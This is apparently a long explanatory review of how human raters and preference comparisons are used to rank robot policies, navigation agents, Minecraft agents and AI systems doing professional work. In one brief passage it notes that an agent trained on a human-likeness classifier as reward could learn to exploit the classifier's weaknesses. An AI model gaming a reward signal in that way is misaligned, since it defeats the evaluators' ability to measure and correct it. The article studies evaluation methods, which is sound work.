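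If two policies have strengths 1 and 0 and no offsets, then on a task of difficulty 0.5 the stronger one alone succeeds 39% of the time and the weaker one alone 14%. On an easy task of difficulty −3, these figures fall to 4.7% and 1.7%. The ratio is about 2.7 to 1 in both cases, so difficulty changes how often a comparison is decisive but not which policy tends to win the decisive ones. Only the offsets can change that. With the default of 60 groups, seven policies have 420 offsets, which the procedure has to estimate from 612 comparisons, using a penalty that keeps them small.

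Atreya and colleagues compared several rankings with the reference:

| Ranking method | Correlation with reference (1 = perfect) | Average worst misordering |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test on fixed tasks | 0.69 | 13% |
| Elo | 0.90 | 5.7% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.97 | 2.7% |
| Task-aware formula | 0.98 | 1.8% |
| Average progress in the compared runs | 0.98 | 1.1% |

The last column shows an average over all policies. The value averaged for each policy is the largest true gap between it and any policy that the method ranks in the wrong order relative to it. The standard test used 17 tasks and 44 runs per policy.

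The setup somewhat favoured the comparisons over the standard test, because the reference comes from the same tasks and evaluators as the comparisons, and 1,224 of its 4,284 runs are runs that the evaluators compared. The standard test used its own tasks. Its low correlation with the reference still suggests that 17 fixed tasks are a poor substitute for hundreds of varied ones. The evidence for the task-aware formula is weaker, since it raised the correlation by only 0.01 over plain Bradley-Terry, with just seven policies to rank.

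When the researchers drew random subsets of their data, about 100 comparisons were enough to produce a ranking that correlated highly with the reference, and further comparisons increased the correlation.

Preferences also reflected differences that progress scores missed. In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator either scored both policies equally but still preferred one, or preferred the one with the lower score. In one case, both policies completed the task, but one dropped the computer mouse it was carrying and had to pick it up again. In another, both picked up and put down a cup they should have pushed, but one then returned to its starting pose while the other kept grabbing at the cup. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of ranking.

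### How certain is the order?

RoboArena kept growing after the first study. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) counts 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 runs by 17 July 2026. That much data might be enough to settle the order of the original seven policies.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) compares policies by average progress and places one above another only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of even one wrong placement in the whole ranking at or below 10%. The remaining pairs are left tied. Evaluators may check the results at any time and decide whether to continue, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test. Even after 5,106 runs, five of the seven policies were still tied for the lead.

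The version of Bradley-Terry that RoboArena's leaderboard uses gave a complete order from the same data, but parts of that order changed as the data grew. The policy PG-FSQ fell from second after 2,450 runs to third after 5,106, swapping places with PG-Diff. In a larger set of 15 policies, one was ranked fourth based on eight comparisons. Badithela and colleagues call some of these Bradley-Terry orders incorrect, but they judge by average progress, and evaluators can prefer a policy that makes less progress on average.

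A ranking can correlate well with the reference after 100 comparisons and still not show which policies are best. One of the seven policies, PG-Bin, made average progress of only about 5%, while the others averaged between 35% and 46%. Any method that scores PG-Bin far below the rest will have a high correlation, however it scores the other six. Badithela and colleagues saw this with a simulator that predicts what a robot's cameras would show. Its scores correlated well with real performance across all seven policies, but the correlation was only 0.05 without PG-Bin. The simulator in *RoboWorld* (2026) did better. Its runs of eight policies matched the RoboArena leaderboard with a correlation of 0.989, and the rank correlation, which a single outlier affects less, was 0.970.

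Telling two closely matched systems apart takes many comparisons. If evaluators prefer A to B 55% of the time, it takes about 780 comparisons of that pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoEval* that one earlier evaluation of robot policies took more than 2,500 runs and more than 100 hours of human labour. At that pace, 780 comparisons of two runs each would take about 60 hours.

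In the largest study so far, *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired up to 30 full-time operators and collected 5,699 blinded comparisons in 41 days at 124 sites, including homes, libraries and factories. They compared eight systems on several types of robot. Five were policies built for robots, and three were general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). Evaluators again recorded a preference, but the main ranking is based on whether each system completed its task. In the statistical model used for the ranking, the chance of success is the logistic function of the system's ability minus the task's difficulty. Evaluators' ratings of difficulty from 1 to 10 provide the initial estimate of task difficulty.

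On average, random subsets of about 1,120 comparisons put 90% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the full data. Reaching 95% took about 4,750 comparisons, but that was more than four-fifths of all the data, so close agreement was almost inevitable. In a harder test, Nguyen and colleagues split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. The two rankings put about 85% of pairs in the same order on two types of robot, but only 59% on the third, a cheap arm called SO-101, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

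Favouring pairs whose order is still uncertain reduces the number of comparisons needed. Nguyen and colleagues reached about 90% agreement with the full ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons this way, whereas random pairs took roughly 1,000.

More data does not help if evaluators are selective about which comparisons they finish. Pertsch (2026) wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had seen some evidence of manipulation and had taken steps to protect the benchmark. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered to evaluate policies but often left assigned evaluations unfinished. Blinding gives limited protection, because an evaluator who recognises a policy by the way it moves could abandon comparisons which that policy is losing. The leaderboard now marks policies that have few evaluations.

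### Where the assumptions fail

Giving each policy a single strength assumes that quality has one dimension. RoboArena's best policy, $\pi_0$-FAST-DROID, had a win rate 67 percentage points above the others' in sorting tasks and 10 points below theirs in opening and closing things. It won every sorting comparison, which suggests that there were few of them. Nguyen and colleagues found larger reversals. On one type of arm, the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ came last of the five policies without training on the tasks, and first when each policy had trained on 100 demonstrations per task. The two tests used different tasks and different starting versions of the policies, so training may not fully explain the change.

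When performance has more than one dimension, the mix of tasks can determine which robot ranks first. Suppose robot A beats robot B in 80% of comparisons that involve drawers and 30% of those that involve sorting. If evaluators choose both kinds equally often, A wins 55% of the time and ranks first. If four-fifths of the tasks are sorting, A wins 40% and ranks second, even though its win rate on each kind of task is unchanged. RoboArena let evaluators choose their tasks, which gave it variety, but the resulting mix may not match the tasks a particular buyer needs done.

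The model also assumes that preferences are consistent, so that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A tends to beat C by more. Preferences can instead be circular. Three nurses might rank the three corridor routes like this:

- wide, stop-and-wait, straight
- stop-and-wait, straight, wide
- straight, wide, stop-and-wait

Two of the three nurses prefer wide to stop-and-wait, two prefer stop-and-wait to straight, and two prefer straight to wide. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each nurse's own preferences are consistent. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three routes the same strength and so predicts an even split for every pair, when the nurses actually split two to one on each.

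One person's preferences can also form a cycle. If the slower robots are politer, a rater who picks the politer robot unless the other is at least five seconds faster would prefer a 34-second run to a 30-second one, a 38-second run to the 34-second one, and the 30-second run to the 38-second one. The psychologist Amos Tversky produced such cycles in experiments with gambles in 1969.

An organiser can check for circular preferences by having each rater compare every pair of options, then counting the groups of three in which each option wins once. Seven policies form 35 groups of three, and a rater who chose at random would make about a quarter of them circular. RoboArena's design does not allow this check on individual evaluators, because they gave only one preference per task. If the pooled results were circular, there would be no way to tell whether the raters or the tasks were responsible.

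Bradley-Terry also counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. Badithela and colleagues describe an erratic policy that completes a task 70% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, and a steady one that always gets 80% or 90% of the way. Average progress is 70% for the erratic policy and 85% for the steady one. But the erratic policy wins 70% of their comparisons, because a complete success beats a near-success, so Bradley-Terry ranks it first however much data there is. That ranking would be reasonable if only complete success had value. But for a robot that delivers medicine to patients' beds, failing completely three times in ten is probably worse than always stopping just short.

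### First place and acceptable performance

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between strengths, so adding 10 to every strength changes none of its predictions. Its scale has no fixed zero, and no strength corresponds to "good enough". A policy can therefore rank first and still fail most tasks. Nguyen and colleagues sorted tasks into six categories and compared five robot policies. MolmoAct2 had the highest relative score in every category but completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks in each, and no policy completed more than 13% in any category.

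Their success model gives more information about absolute performance than Bradley-Terry does, because it estimates the difficulty of tasks as well as the ability of systems. A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty should succeed half the time. Here, though, the raw figures show absolute performance clearly enough. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 for difficulty and 0.4% on those they rated 9 or 10. In the separate test with demonstrations, no policy completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid robot, and the first-place policy averaged 23.2% progress.

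The hospital could give its ranking a reference point by including a performance that the ward already accepts, such as a recording of a porter making the same delivery. The nurses would also need to judge acceptability directly, because a version that usually loses to the porter may still be acceptable, and one that usually wins may still sometimes hit a patient. Progress scores can't replace that judgement. In the test with demonstrations, evaluators could stop a run that risked damaging the robot or nearby objects, and that run scored 0, the same as one in which the robot achieved nothing. They ended one policy's drawer trials after a single run and another's microwave trials after nine. Nguyen and colleagues mark both cases in their results, but the averages don't distinguish them from ordinary failures.

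## Judging navigation

Navigation is a convenient task for studying raters because arrival is easy to check. Researchers can take agents that all reach their goal and ask people about the rest of the performance. They have mostly asked whether the movement looks human in video games, and how safe or friendly it seemed with robots. The same trajectory can be rated well on one question and badly on the other.

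### The Navigation Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the conversation with pairs of short videos. In each video, a human player or one of two AI agents controlled a character running to one of 16 possible goals on a large map in a commercial video game. The symbolic agent received a few numbers, such as its position and the direction of the goal, and the hybrid agent also received a coarse depth image of the scene. Both agents had learned by trial and error from a reward for approaching and reaching the goal.

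The researchers removed clues that had nothing to do with navigation. For example, they cut the last seconds of the human videos because players stood still while ending the recording.

Sixty Microsoft employees rated videos in two groups of 30. Each rater watched ten pairs of videos and answered "Which video is more likely to be human?" for each pair. Six pairs compared a human player with an agent, which was the hybrid agent for the first group and the symbolic agent for the second. The other four pairs compared the two agents. In the human-agent pairs, the first group picked the human player 84% of the time and the second group 77%. The majority picked the human player in all 12 of these pairs.

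The comparisons between the agents were less stable. The first group chose the hybrid agent as more human-like 78% of the time, and the second group only 62%. Devlin and colleagues suspect that raters' idea of what looks human shifts with the videos they have already seen. The difference could also come from the videos themselves, because the 20 trials used 40 videos, so the groups apparently saw different pairs, and only four pairs per group. The researchers matched the characteristics of the videos across groups and think this explanation unlikely, but their significance test covers only chance differences between raters.

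The results also fit poorly with a single scale of human-likeness. If the human player beats the hybrid agent 84% of the time and the symbolic agent 77%, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the symbolic agent will beat the hybrid about 61% of the time, but both groups preferred the hybrid.

### Classifiers in place of raters

Human judgements are too slow and expensive to collect after every round of training, so Devlin and colleagues also built six classifiers to stand in for raters. Some received the character's positions, others the video frames, and others a single image summarising the run. The researchers trained them on 100 human runs and 198 agent runs, each labelled by its true origin rather than by raters' judgements.

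The researchers then tested the classifiers on the videos the raters had seen. The two that used only positions did best, picking the human player in 85% of the human-agent pairs, or about ten of the 12. The worst scored 58%. Classifiers given the full video did worse than the position-based ones, probably because they had learned incidental details of the training videos.

When comparing pairs of agents, the classifiers agreed with the majority of raters between 23% and 53% of the time, while chance would average 50%. Their rankings of these pairs correlated negatively with the raters' in all six cases, though the correlations varied a lot between training runs. This failure is unsurprising because both agents had the same training label, so the classifiers had no information about which one was closer to a person. A classifier that can separate people from current agents may therefore be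 unable to show whether a new agent is an improvement. Devlin and colleagues also advise against using such a classifier as a training reward, because an agent can learn to exploit its weaknesses.

### The 2023 follow-up

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) tried to build an agent that would pass as human. They noticed that the two earlier agents swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved oddly slowly. They modified the hybrid agent's design by adding a small penalty for each fault and finer steering, with 14 possible actions instead of eight. After training, all three agents needed about 12 seconds to reach a goal, so skill could not explain differences in the ratings.

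The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each judged six pairs of videos, comparing a human player with the same agent every time. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the rater chose the human player's video.

| Agent | Raters | Median accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83–1.00 |
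| New agent | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 |

Raters judged the new agent far less accurately than the symbolic one, but were about as confident. Video game experience did not measurably affect their accuracy.

Milani and colleagues sorted 395 of the written explanations by the reasons they contained. Smoothness of movement came up most, making up about 40% of the reasons for calling a video human-like and 49% of the reasons for calling one not human-like. Raters also often mentioned whether the character responded to its surroundings and whether it seemed to know where it was going. Collisions were a separate category but not among the three most common.

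Raters gave much the same reasons for their judgments of the hybrid agent and the new one, so their explanations may reflect what people expect of machines more than what was in the videos. Raters who were right more than 80% of the time tended to describe smooth movement as human, while less accurate raters more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. The explanations also don't show which change made the new agent convincing, because Milani and colleagues made all the changes at once.

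### Why chance-level accuracy does not prove equivalence

Milani and colleagues decided in advance that an agent would pass if the 95% confidence interval for the median accuracy included 0.5, and the new agent passed. But an interval can include 0.5 simply because the study is small, so recruiting fewer raters makes it easier for an agent to pass. If raters picked the human player in 13 of 20 independent judgements, for example, the interval for their true accuracy would run from about 41% to 85%. The agent would pass, even though the data would also be consistent with raters who are right 85% of the time.

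The interval of 0.50 to 0.50 is so narrow partly because of the method. Each rater judged six pairs, so an individual accuracy can only be a multiple of one-sixth, and the median of 92 such values rarely differs from 0.5. When the researchers repeated the calculation with random sets of 50 raters, the interval averaged 0.44 to 0.63. Even with a median of 0.5, a minority of raters may be good at telling the difference.

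An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses how much detectability would be negligible, for example an accuracy between 40% and 60%. To pass at the usual 5% level, the study's 90% confidence interval for accuracy must lie entirely between those limits. A small study now fails because its interval is too wide. If the true accuracy is 50%, an evaluator needs about 215 independent judgements for an 80% chance of passing, or about 860 if the limits are 45% and 55%.

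The lower limit also matters, because if raters chose the human player only 30% of the time, they could tell the two apart and were merely attaching the wrong labels. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) similarly puts a machine's best possible result at 50%. It also describes a much looser standard that people often cite, under which a machine passes if no more than about two-thirds of the judges identify it.

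The 92 raters made 552 judgements, but they all watched the same six pairs of videos, so the judgements were not independent. To show whether the agent's other runs look human, the study needed more videos rather than more raters.

### Human-like, good and acceptable

Devlin and colleagues asked which video was "more likely to be human", a question about who was at the controls. Milani and colleagues instead asked which one "navigates more like a human would in the real world", because they wanted believable game characters and did not want to deceive players about who controlled them.

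A video game character can seem to be controlled by a human without moving as a person would in real life. Players of action games often strafe, which means moving sideways while facing forward, so strafing suggests a human is playing, but hardly anyone walks down a street that way. One rater thought a video looked human because the character bumped into a wall, as players do when they get distracted. Another objected to a jump from a height that would badly hurt a person in real life.

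Many raters may have missed the change of wording. Of 53 explanations the researchers checked, 11 clearly referred to playing a game, two clearly referred to real life, and 40 could have meant either. Milani and colleagues suspect that asking about gaming experience first led raters to think of the game. They recommend asking raters both questions to make the contrast obvious. The scoring has a related problem, because a human player's video is by definition the right answer to the first question but need not show how a person would move in the real world.

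Neither question measures how good the navigation was. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that people sometimes behave unintelligently and that intelligent behaviour can be unlike a human's. A hospital porter who looks at a phone and drifts into a patient's path is moving in a human way, but this would be unacceptable on a ward. A robot that always slows down at the same distance from a patient would be easy to recognise as a machine, but nurses might prefer it to the porter.

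Human-likeness can still be useful. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that people find it easier to predict and work with a system that behaves as people do. If evaluators want human-likeness for this reason, they could test predictability directly by pausing the video and asking raters where the robot will go next.

Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which matches people's results, from human-like performance, which also matches their errors, their uncertainty and the variation between them. They gave 117 people questions from nine tests of AI systems, each with one official answer. On average, the participants agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. A system that always gave the official answer would therefore get full marks without answering as people do. Similarly, a navigation agent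 that always replayed one player's best run would look human in any single video, but its runs would lack the variation found in a group of people.

### Comparing whole sets of trajectories

A permutation test can compare all of an agent's runs with all of the human runs at once. Suppose an evaluator has 100 human runs, 50 agent runs and a measure of the distance between the two sets. The evaluator randomly splits the combined runs into new sets of 100 and 50, measures the distance again, and repeats this many times. If hardly any of the random splits give a distance as large as the original, chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the human and agent runs.

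Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, adapted this idea to produce a score for similarity:

1. Cut each run into overlapping snippets of a few time steps and shift every snippet so that it starts at the same point. Take equally many snippets from each run, so that long runs don't dominate.
2. Draw 250 snippets from the human set and 250 from the agent set, and measure the distance between the two samples. Do this 1,000 times, and note the value that a tenth of the distances fall below.
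3. Pool all the snippets, draw two samples of 250 from the pool, and measure the distance between them. Do this 1,000 times as well.
4. The score is the share of distances from the pool that exceed the value noted in step 2.

The distance, called maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$D = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where $k$ is the similarity of two snippets, close to 1 for nearly identical movements and close to 0 for very different ones. The bars stand for averages over human pairs, agent pairs and mixed pairs. If human snippets resemble agent snippets as much as they resemble each other, $D$ is about 0. The two sets of distances then look alike, and the score comes out near 90%.

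Strictly speaking, this is bootstrap resampling, because the same snippet can appear more than once in a sample. Colbert and Saeedi chose it because an earlier permutation test using the same distance almost always returned 0, which didn't help rank agents.

On the recordings from the 2021 study, with snippets of four steps, two random halves of the human runs scored 90.5% against each other. Against the human runs, the hybrid agent scored 19.6% and the symbolic agent 8.6%. The raters had put the agents in the same order, but with only two agents, a random order would match theirs half the time. The scores also depend on the settings. If step 2 uses the median distance instead of the lowest tenth, the hybrid agent's score drops from 19.6% to 1.7%. The scores can therefore rank agents under one set of settings, but they are not an absolute measure of how human-like an agent is.

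The score also depends on which humans are compared. When Colbert and Saeedi split the 2021 recordings at random, the same players could appear in both halves, which made a high score likely. In a maze game of their own, they kept two players separate, and the players scored only 70.1% against each other. An agent that learned by trial and error scored 74.2% against the two players combined, so by this measure it was closer to them than they were to each other. With 16-step snippets, the players scored higher than the agent, 79.4% to 74.7%. A second agent, which followed a ready-made map of walkable areas, scored 0% throughout.

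The snippets contain only changes of position, not walls, goals or other people, so a robot that moved exactly as porters do could score well even while driving into a nurse.

### Robots among people

When a robot shares a corridor with people, its performance is judged partly by how they react. Francis and colleagues define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it "is not degraded or is even enhanced". Many of the conventions come from human conduct, such as which side to pass on, or calling "corner" before a blind corner as restaurant staff do. But the definition doesn't require the robot to move like a person. For example, Francis and colleagues say that a delivery robot should arguably keep further from people than a robot that guides them.

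Constant caution does not satisfy the definition either. If four drivers reach a crossroads together and all wait, nobody gets through until one goes first or waves the others on. The hospital robot that stopped in a doorway had the same problem.

Because surveys are expensive, Trepella and colleagues (2025) looked for measurements that could partly replace them. Their eleven measures matched the human ratings only after they picked out the best subset. The study included three runs in each of eight situations, such as passing a person in a corridor or turning a blind corner. Raters scored each run from 1 to 5 on unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and avoidance foresight, meaning how early the robot adjusted its path to avoid a collision. Their ratings distinguished between the three runs in every situation, so random answers alone don't explain the poor match.

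The best subset of measures combined the robot's average speed, its distance to the nearest person, the shares of time it spent within 0.45 metres of someone and between 0.45 and 1.2 metres away, and social work per second. Social work adds up the strength of the imaginary forces in a model that treats people and robots as if they pushed each other away. On its own, it did not correlate well with any of the four ratings. Distance to people correlated with unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight. Smoothness, the quality that raters of the video-game agents mentioned most, was the hardest to measure. The researchers expected it to follow the total amount of turning, but only the time to the goal correlated well enough with it.

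The analysis may have understated how well the measures matched the human ratings, because the researchers rescaled each measure within each situation but left the ratings on a common scale. The best of three runs always got a 1 on each measure, even if all three were bad. Three poor runs in a difficult corner could therefore get low ratings from people and still include a top score on every measure.

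### Where the rater stands

The raters in the 2025 study watched animations from above, which show distances and speeds clearly but cannot convey what it is like to have a robot drive past. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by showing 24 people the same robot movements in virtual reality from three viewpoints: from above, as the pedestrian the robot passed at 0.95 metres, and as another pedestrian 2.53 metres away.

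People rated how disturbing the robot was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 2.3 from above, 2.2 from the far pedestrian's position and 2.7 from the near pedestrian's position. They found the robot significantly more disturbing from the near view than from the other two. Immersion alone is unlikely to explain this, because the far view was just as immersive. Ratings of sociability (how warm, trustworthy, likeable and friendly the robot seemed) did not differ significantly between the near view and the view from above. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sociability scores from overhead simulations are not valid for people on the ground, but their data support this only for disturbance.

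They also had the robot nod at the participant as it approached. From the near pedestrian's viewpoint, this raised sociability from 3.5 to 4.5 but did not reduce disturbance. The robot slowed to 60% of its normal speed while nodding, so some of the improvement may be due to the slower approach.

In the Turin laboratory, Trepella and colleagues collected ratings from 30 people who had shared the room with a real robot during 320 runs, in the hallway and seven other situations. In the two situations that the researchers analysed most closely, versions of the steering software that kept further away also got higher safety ratings. This pattern did not hold in a narrow turn. There, the version called SFM-DWA kept the largest average minimum distance, 0.83 metres, but had the lowest overall rating, 2.38 out of 5. The version called MPPI came within 0.50 metres and had the highest overall rating,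 3.85, and participants also rated it slightly safer than SFM-DWA.

SFM-DWA was so cautious that it stopped mid-turn just as a pedestrian appeared, and it failed to reach its goal in four of five runs. Every participant who rated its naturalness in that situation gave it the minimum score of 1, while MPPI averaged 3.9. This gap and a similar one with SFM-MPPI were the only significant differences between human ratings in the study. The participants were 20 to 40 years old and mostly men, and older patients might give more weight to distance.

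### Who gives way

A person can make a bad robot look good by stepping aside. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, demonstrated this in a simulation in which a robot and a person approach each other head-on from 20 metres apart:

| Who gives way | Average clearance | Time to predicted collision, at its lowest | Robot's highest acceleration | Responsibility (robot / person) |
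|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person | 1.18 | 3.63 | 0.00 | 0 / 1 |
| Only the robot | 1.18 | 3.63 | 0.14 | 1 / 0 |
| Both | 1.54 | 4.79 | 0.05 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

Clearance and time to collision are identical in the first two rows because they measure the pair rather than either party alone. Acceleration differs, but the robot that ignores the person scores better on it, since a robot that never swerves moves very smoothly.

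The last column is a measure that Wenzel and Probst propose. It starts from the distance $d$ at which the two would pass if neither changed speed or direction. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ as the radii of the robot and the person, the potential for conflict at that moment is

$$C = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{r_1 + r_2}\right)$$

If both radii are 0.3 metres and the robot and the person are on course to pass with their centres 0.15 metres apart, $C$ is 0.75. At each time step, software calculates how much the robot's latest change of movement reduced $C$ and how much the person's did. Each party's responsibility is the sum of its reductions divided by the initial value of $C$.

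Another way to find out who is inconvenienced is to measure the people as well as the robot. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) records how many goals each person reaches per second, how much they turn unnecessarily and how sharply they change speed, and surveys them about discomfort and workload. Such measures would have detected the patient's delay on the straight hospital route.

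Wenzel and Probst tested their measure only on simulated agents, so we don't yet know whether it matches the judgement of real pedestrians. Even if it does, a responsibility of 0 is not always a fault, because everyone in a corridor should make way for a crash cart.

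## Judging planning, construction and professional work

Most agents in the navigation studies reached their goal, so raters could concentrate on how they moved. Building a house, writing a research plan or making an animated advertisement has no equally clear endpoint. Evaluators first have to decide whether the agent did the job at all, which often depends on the quality of the work.

### Building in Minecraft

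The MineRL BASALT competitions used the same four Minecraft tasks in 2021 and 2022, none of which had a scoring formula. In 2022 an agent had three minutes to find a cave without digging down from the surface. It had five minutes to make a beautiful waterfall and choose a spot to photograph it from. It also had five minutes to fence in at least two animals of the same kind next to a village house. For the last task, it had twelve minutes to build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything, and then had to turn around slowly to show all the walls and the roof.

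*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers judged the 2022 entries. They ran every agent in the same game worlds and showed the videos in pairs to workers on Mechanical Turk. Workers needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate above 99%, and had to answer questions about Minecraft. For each pair, the workers chose the better performance or called a draw, and gave a written reason. The organisers discarded 417 answers, about 12%, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant reasons.

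That left 3,049 comparisons by 65 raters. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, published all of them as a dataset and put the total working time at 273 hours, or a little over five minutes per comparison. The organisers turned the comparisons into a TrueSkill rating for each task. They then subtracted the average rating of all competitors and divided by the spread, which gave these scores:

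| Competitor | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better human player | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

A score of 0 is the average for these entrants, so a different set of entrants would have changed everyone's scores. Still, the gap between people and agents is large on every task. Two of the dataset's authors played as the human experts, and the weaker one averaged 2.17.

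Raters also answered more specific questions, such as whether each player had made a waterfall, who had chosen the better location and who seemed more human-like. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as the human players did but did much worse on every other criterion, including the location and the picture, which a pass-or-fail check for a waterfall would have missed. In the cave task, the agent was reasonably good at going where caves were likely to be but struggled to find one, so Milani and colleagues suspect that its cave detector was the weak point.

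They also suggest using the random agent to check whether raters' answers make sense, since it should do badly on every question except which player caused the least harm. An agent that builds nothing rarely damages a village, so low harm counts in an agent's favour only if the agent also does the task.

The raters judged the performance in the videos, as they were asked to, rather than the merit of the method behind it, so their verdicts did not always favour the methods that the organisers wanted to encourage. The competition was meant to promote agents that learn from human feedback, but GoUp wrote scripts for putting up pillars, walls and doors, and combined them with software that recognised animals and flat ground. A team called KAIROS trained its agent on people's preferences between videos, much as the organisers had hoped. It scored −0.36, slightly below the baseline, but received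 a research prize.

In 2021, raters called a draw in 80% of comparisons. In 2022, draw rates were 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls and 44% for both animal pens and houses. The 2022 raters picked a winner in 1,914 of 3,049 comparisons; at the 2021 draw rate, they would have picked one in only about 610. Better agents may explain part of the change, because the 2022 teams could start from a model that could already move around the Minecraft world. But the organisers had also replaced a small group of hired contractors with the Mechanical Turk workers. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed the new raters to judge some of the 2021 videos.

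A draw is also hard to interpret. The raters chose it when two solutions seemed equally good, so it could mean that both agents succeeded or that both failed, for example by leaving the pen empty.

In 2023, Milani and colleagues wrote that no agent had yet matched the human players on these tasks. Agents have since done well at Minecraft goals that a program can check. Google DeepMind's DreamerV3, for example, learned to mine diamonds without human demonstrations. That task is long and difficult, but the game records whether the player has a diamond, which it doesn't do for whether a house suits its village.

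### Judging a plan before anyone carries it out

The animal pen takes some planning, because the agent has to put up the fence, lure the animals with the right food and keep them inside. A rater who sees an empty pen can't tell whether the agent had a bad plan or a good one but failed to steer a pig through the gate. Reading the plan would settle this, but the rater would then have to predict what would happen if somebody followed it.

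Pencharz and colleagues' study of laboratory plans gives little idea of how reliable such predictions are. Its two experts often disagreed with the grading software, but that doesn't show how often they would agree with each other, or whether the plans they downgraded would have failed in a laboratory.

It would be fairly easy to measure how well two experts agree by having them independently score the same plans, including plans that the software had rejected. Testing whether they are right would take much more work, because somebody would have to carry out the plans, including some with low scores in case the experts had turned down good ones. A plan's success is only weak evidence of good judgement if nobody tried the alternatives.

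### Work that a client would accept

In professional work, evaluators can compare an AI system's product with one that a paid expert made for the same assignment. OpenAI's GDPval, announced in September 2025, does this for 44 occupations in nine industries. Experienced professionals see one piece of work by a person and one by a model, both from their own field, and choose the better one without knowing which is which. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* gives the example of investment bankers comparing overviews of the competitors in last-mile delivery, the final leg of a parcel's journey.

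CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality* reports the first results, from 220 tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 won or drew 47% of its comparisons and GPT-5 won or drew 38.8%. These figures look closer to equality than they are, because a draw counts in the model's favour. If a model and the professionals were equally good, each would win half of the comparisons that did not end in a draw. The model's figure would then be

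$$\frac{1-d}{2} + d = 50\% + \frac{d}{2}$$

where $d$ is the share of draws. With draws in a tenth of the comparisons, for example, an equal model would score 55%.

More recent GDPval results often come from GDPval-AA, the version with an AI grader, and rank models against each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 an Elo rating of 1,861 on the second edition of GDPval-AA, over 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons with the other model. It does not measure how often either model's work would be as good as a professional's.

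The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000, or an average of $600 each. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9, according to 新智元's Chinese-language article *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human evaluators open everything the agent delivers, compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

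The index's main figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. This standard differs slightly from client acceptance, because a client might accept a logo that is slightly worse than the professional's, or reject both. But the professional's version gives evaluators a common reference point, which they would lack if each had to imagine a client's expectations.

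The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Press reports in July 2026 gave 16.1% for Fable 5, probably because some projects were unfinished. 新智元 explains that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, and that the rate would be 14.6% if the agent had failed the other 22. Both 16.1% and 14.6% fit 35 successes, while 15.8% fits 38 out of 240, so the evaluators presumably completed the remaining projects later.

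The increase from 2.5% is only partly due to better models. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer agents better tools, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work, as a demanding client would, until the first agent had improved it. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the other two models had $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run. The rates therefore measure each model together with its tools and budget.

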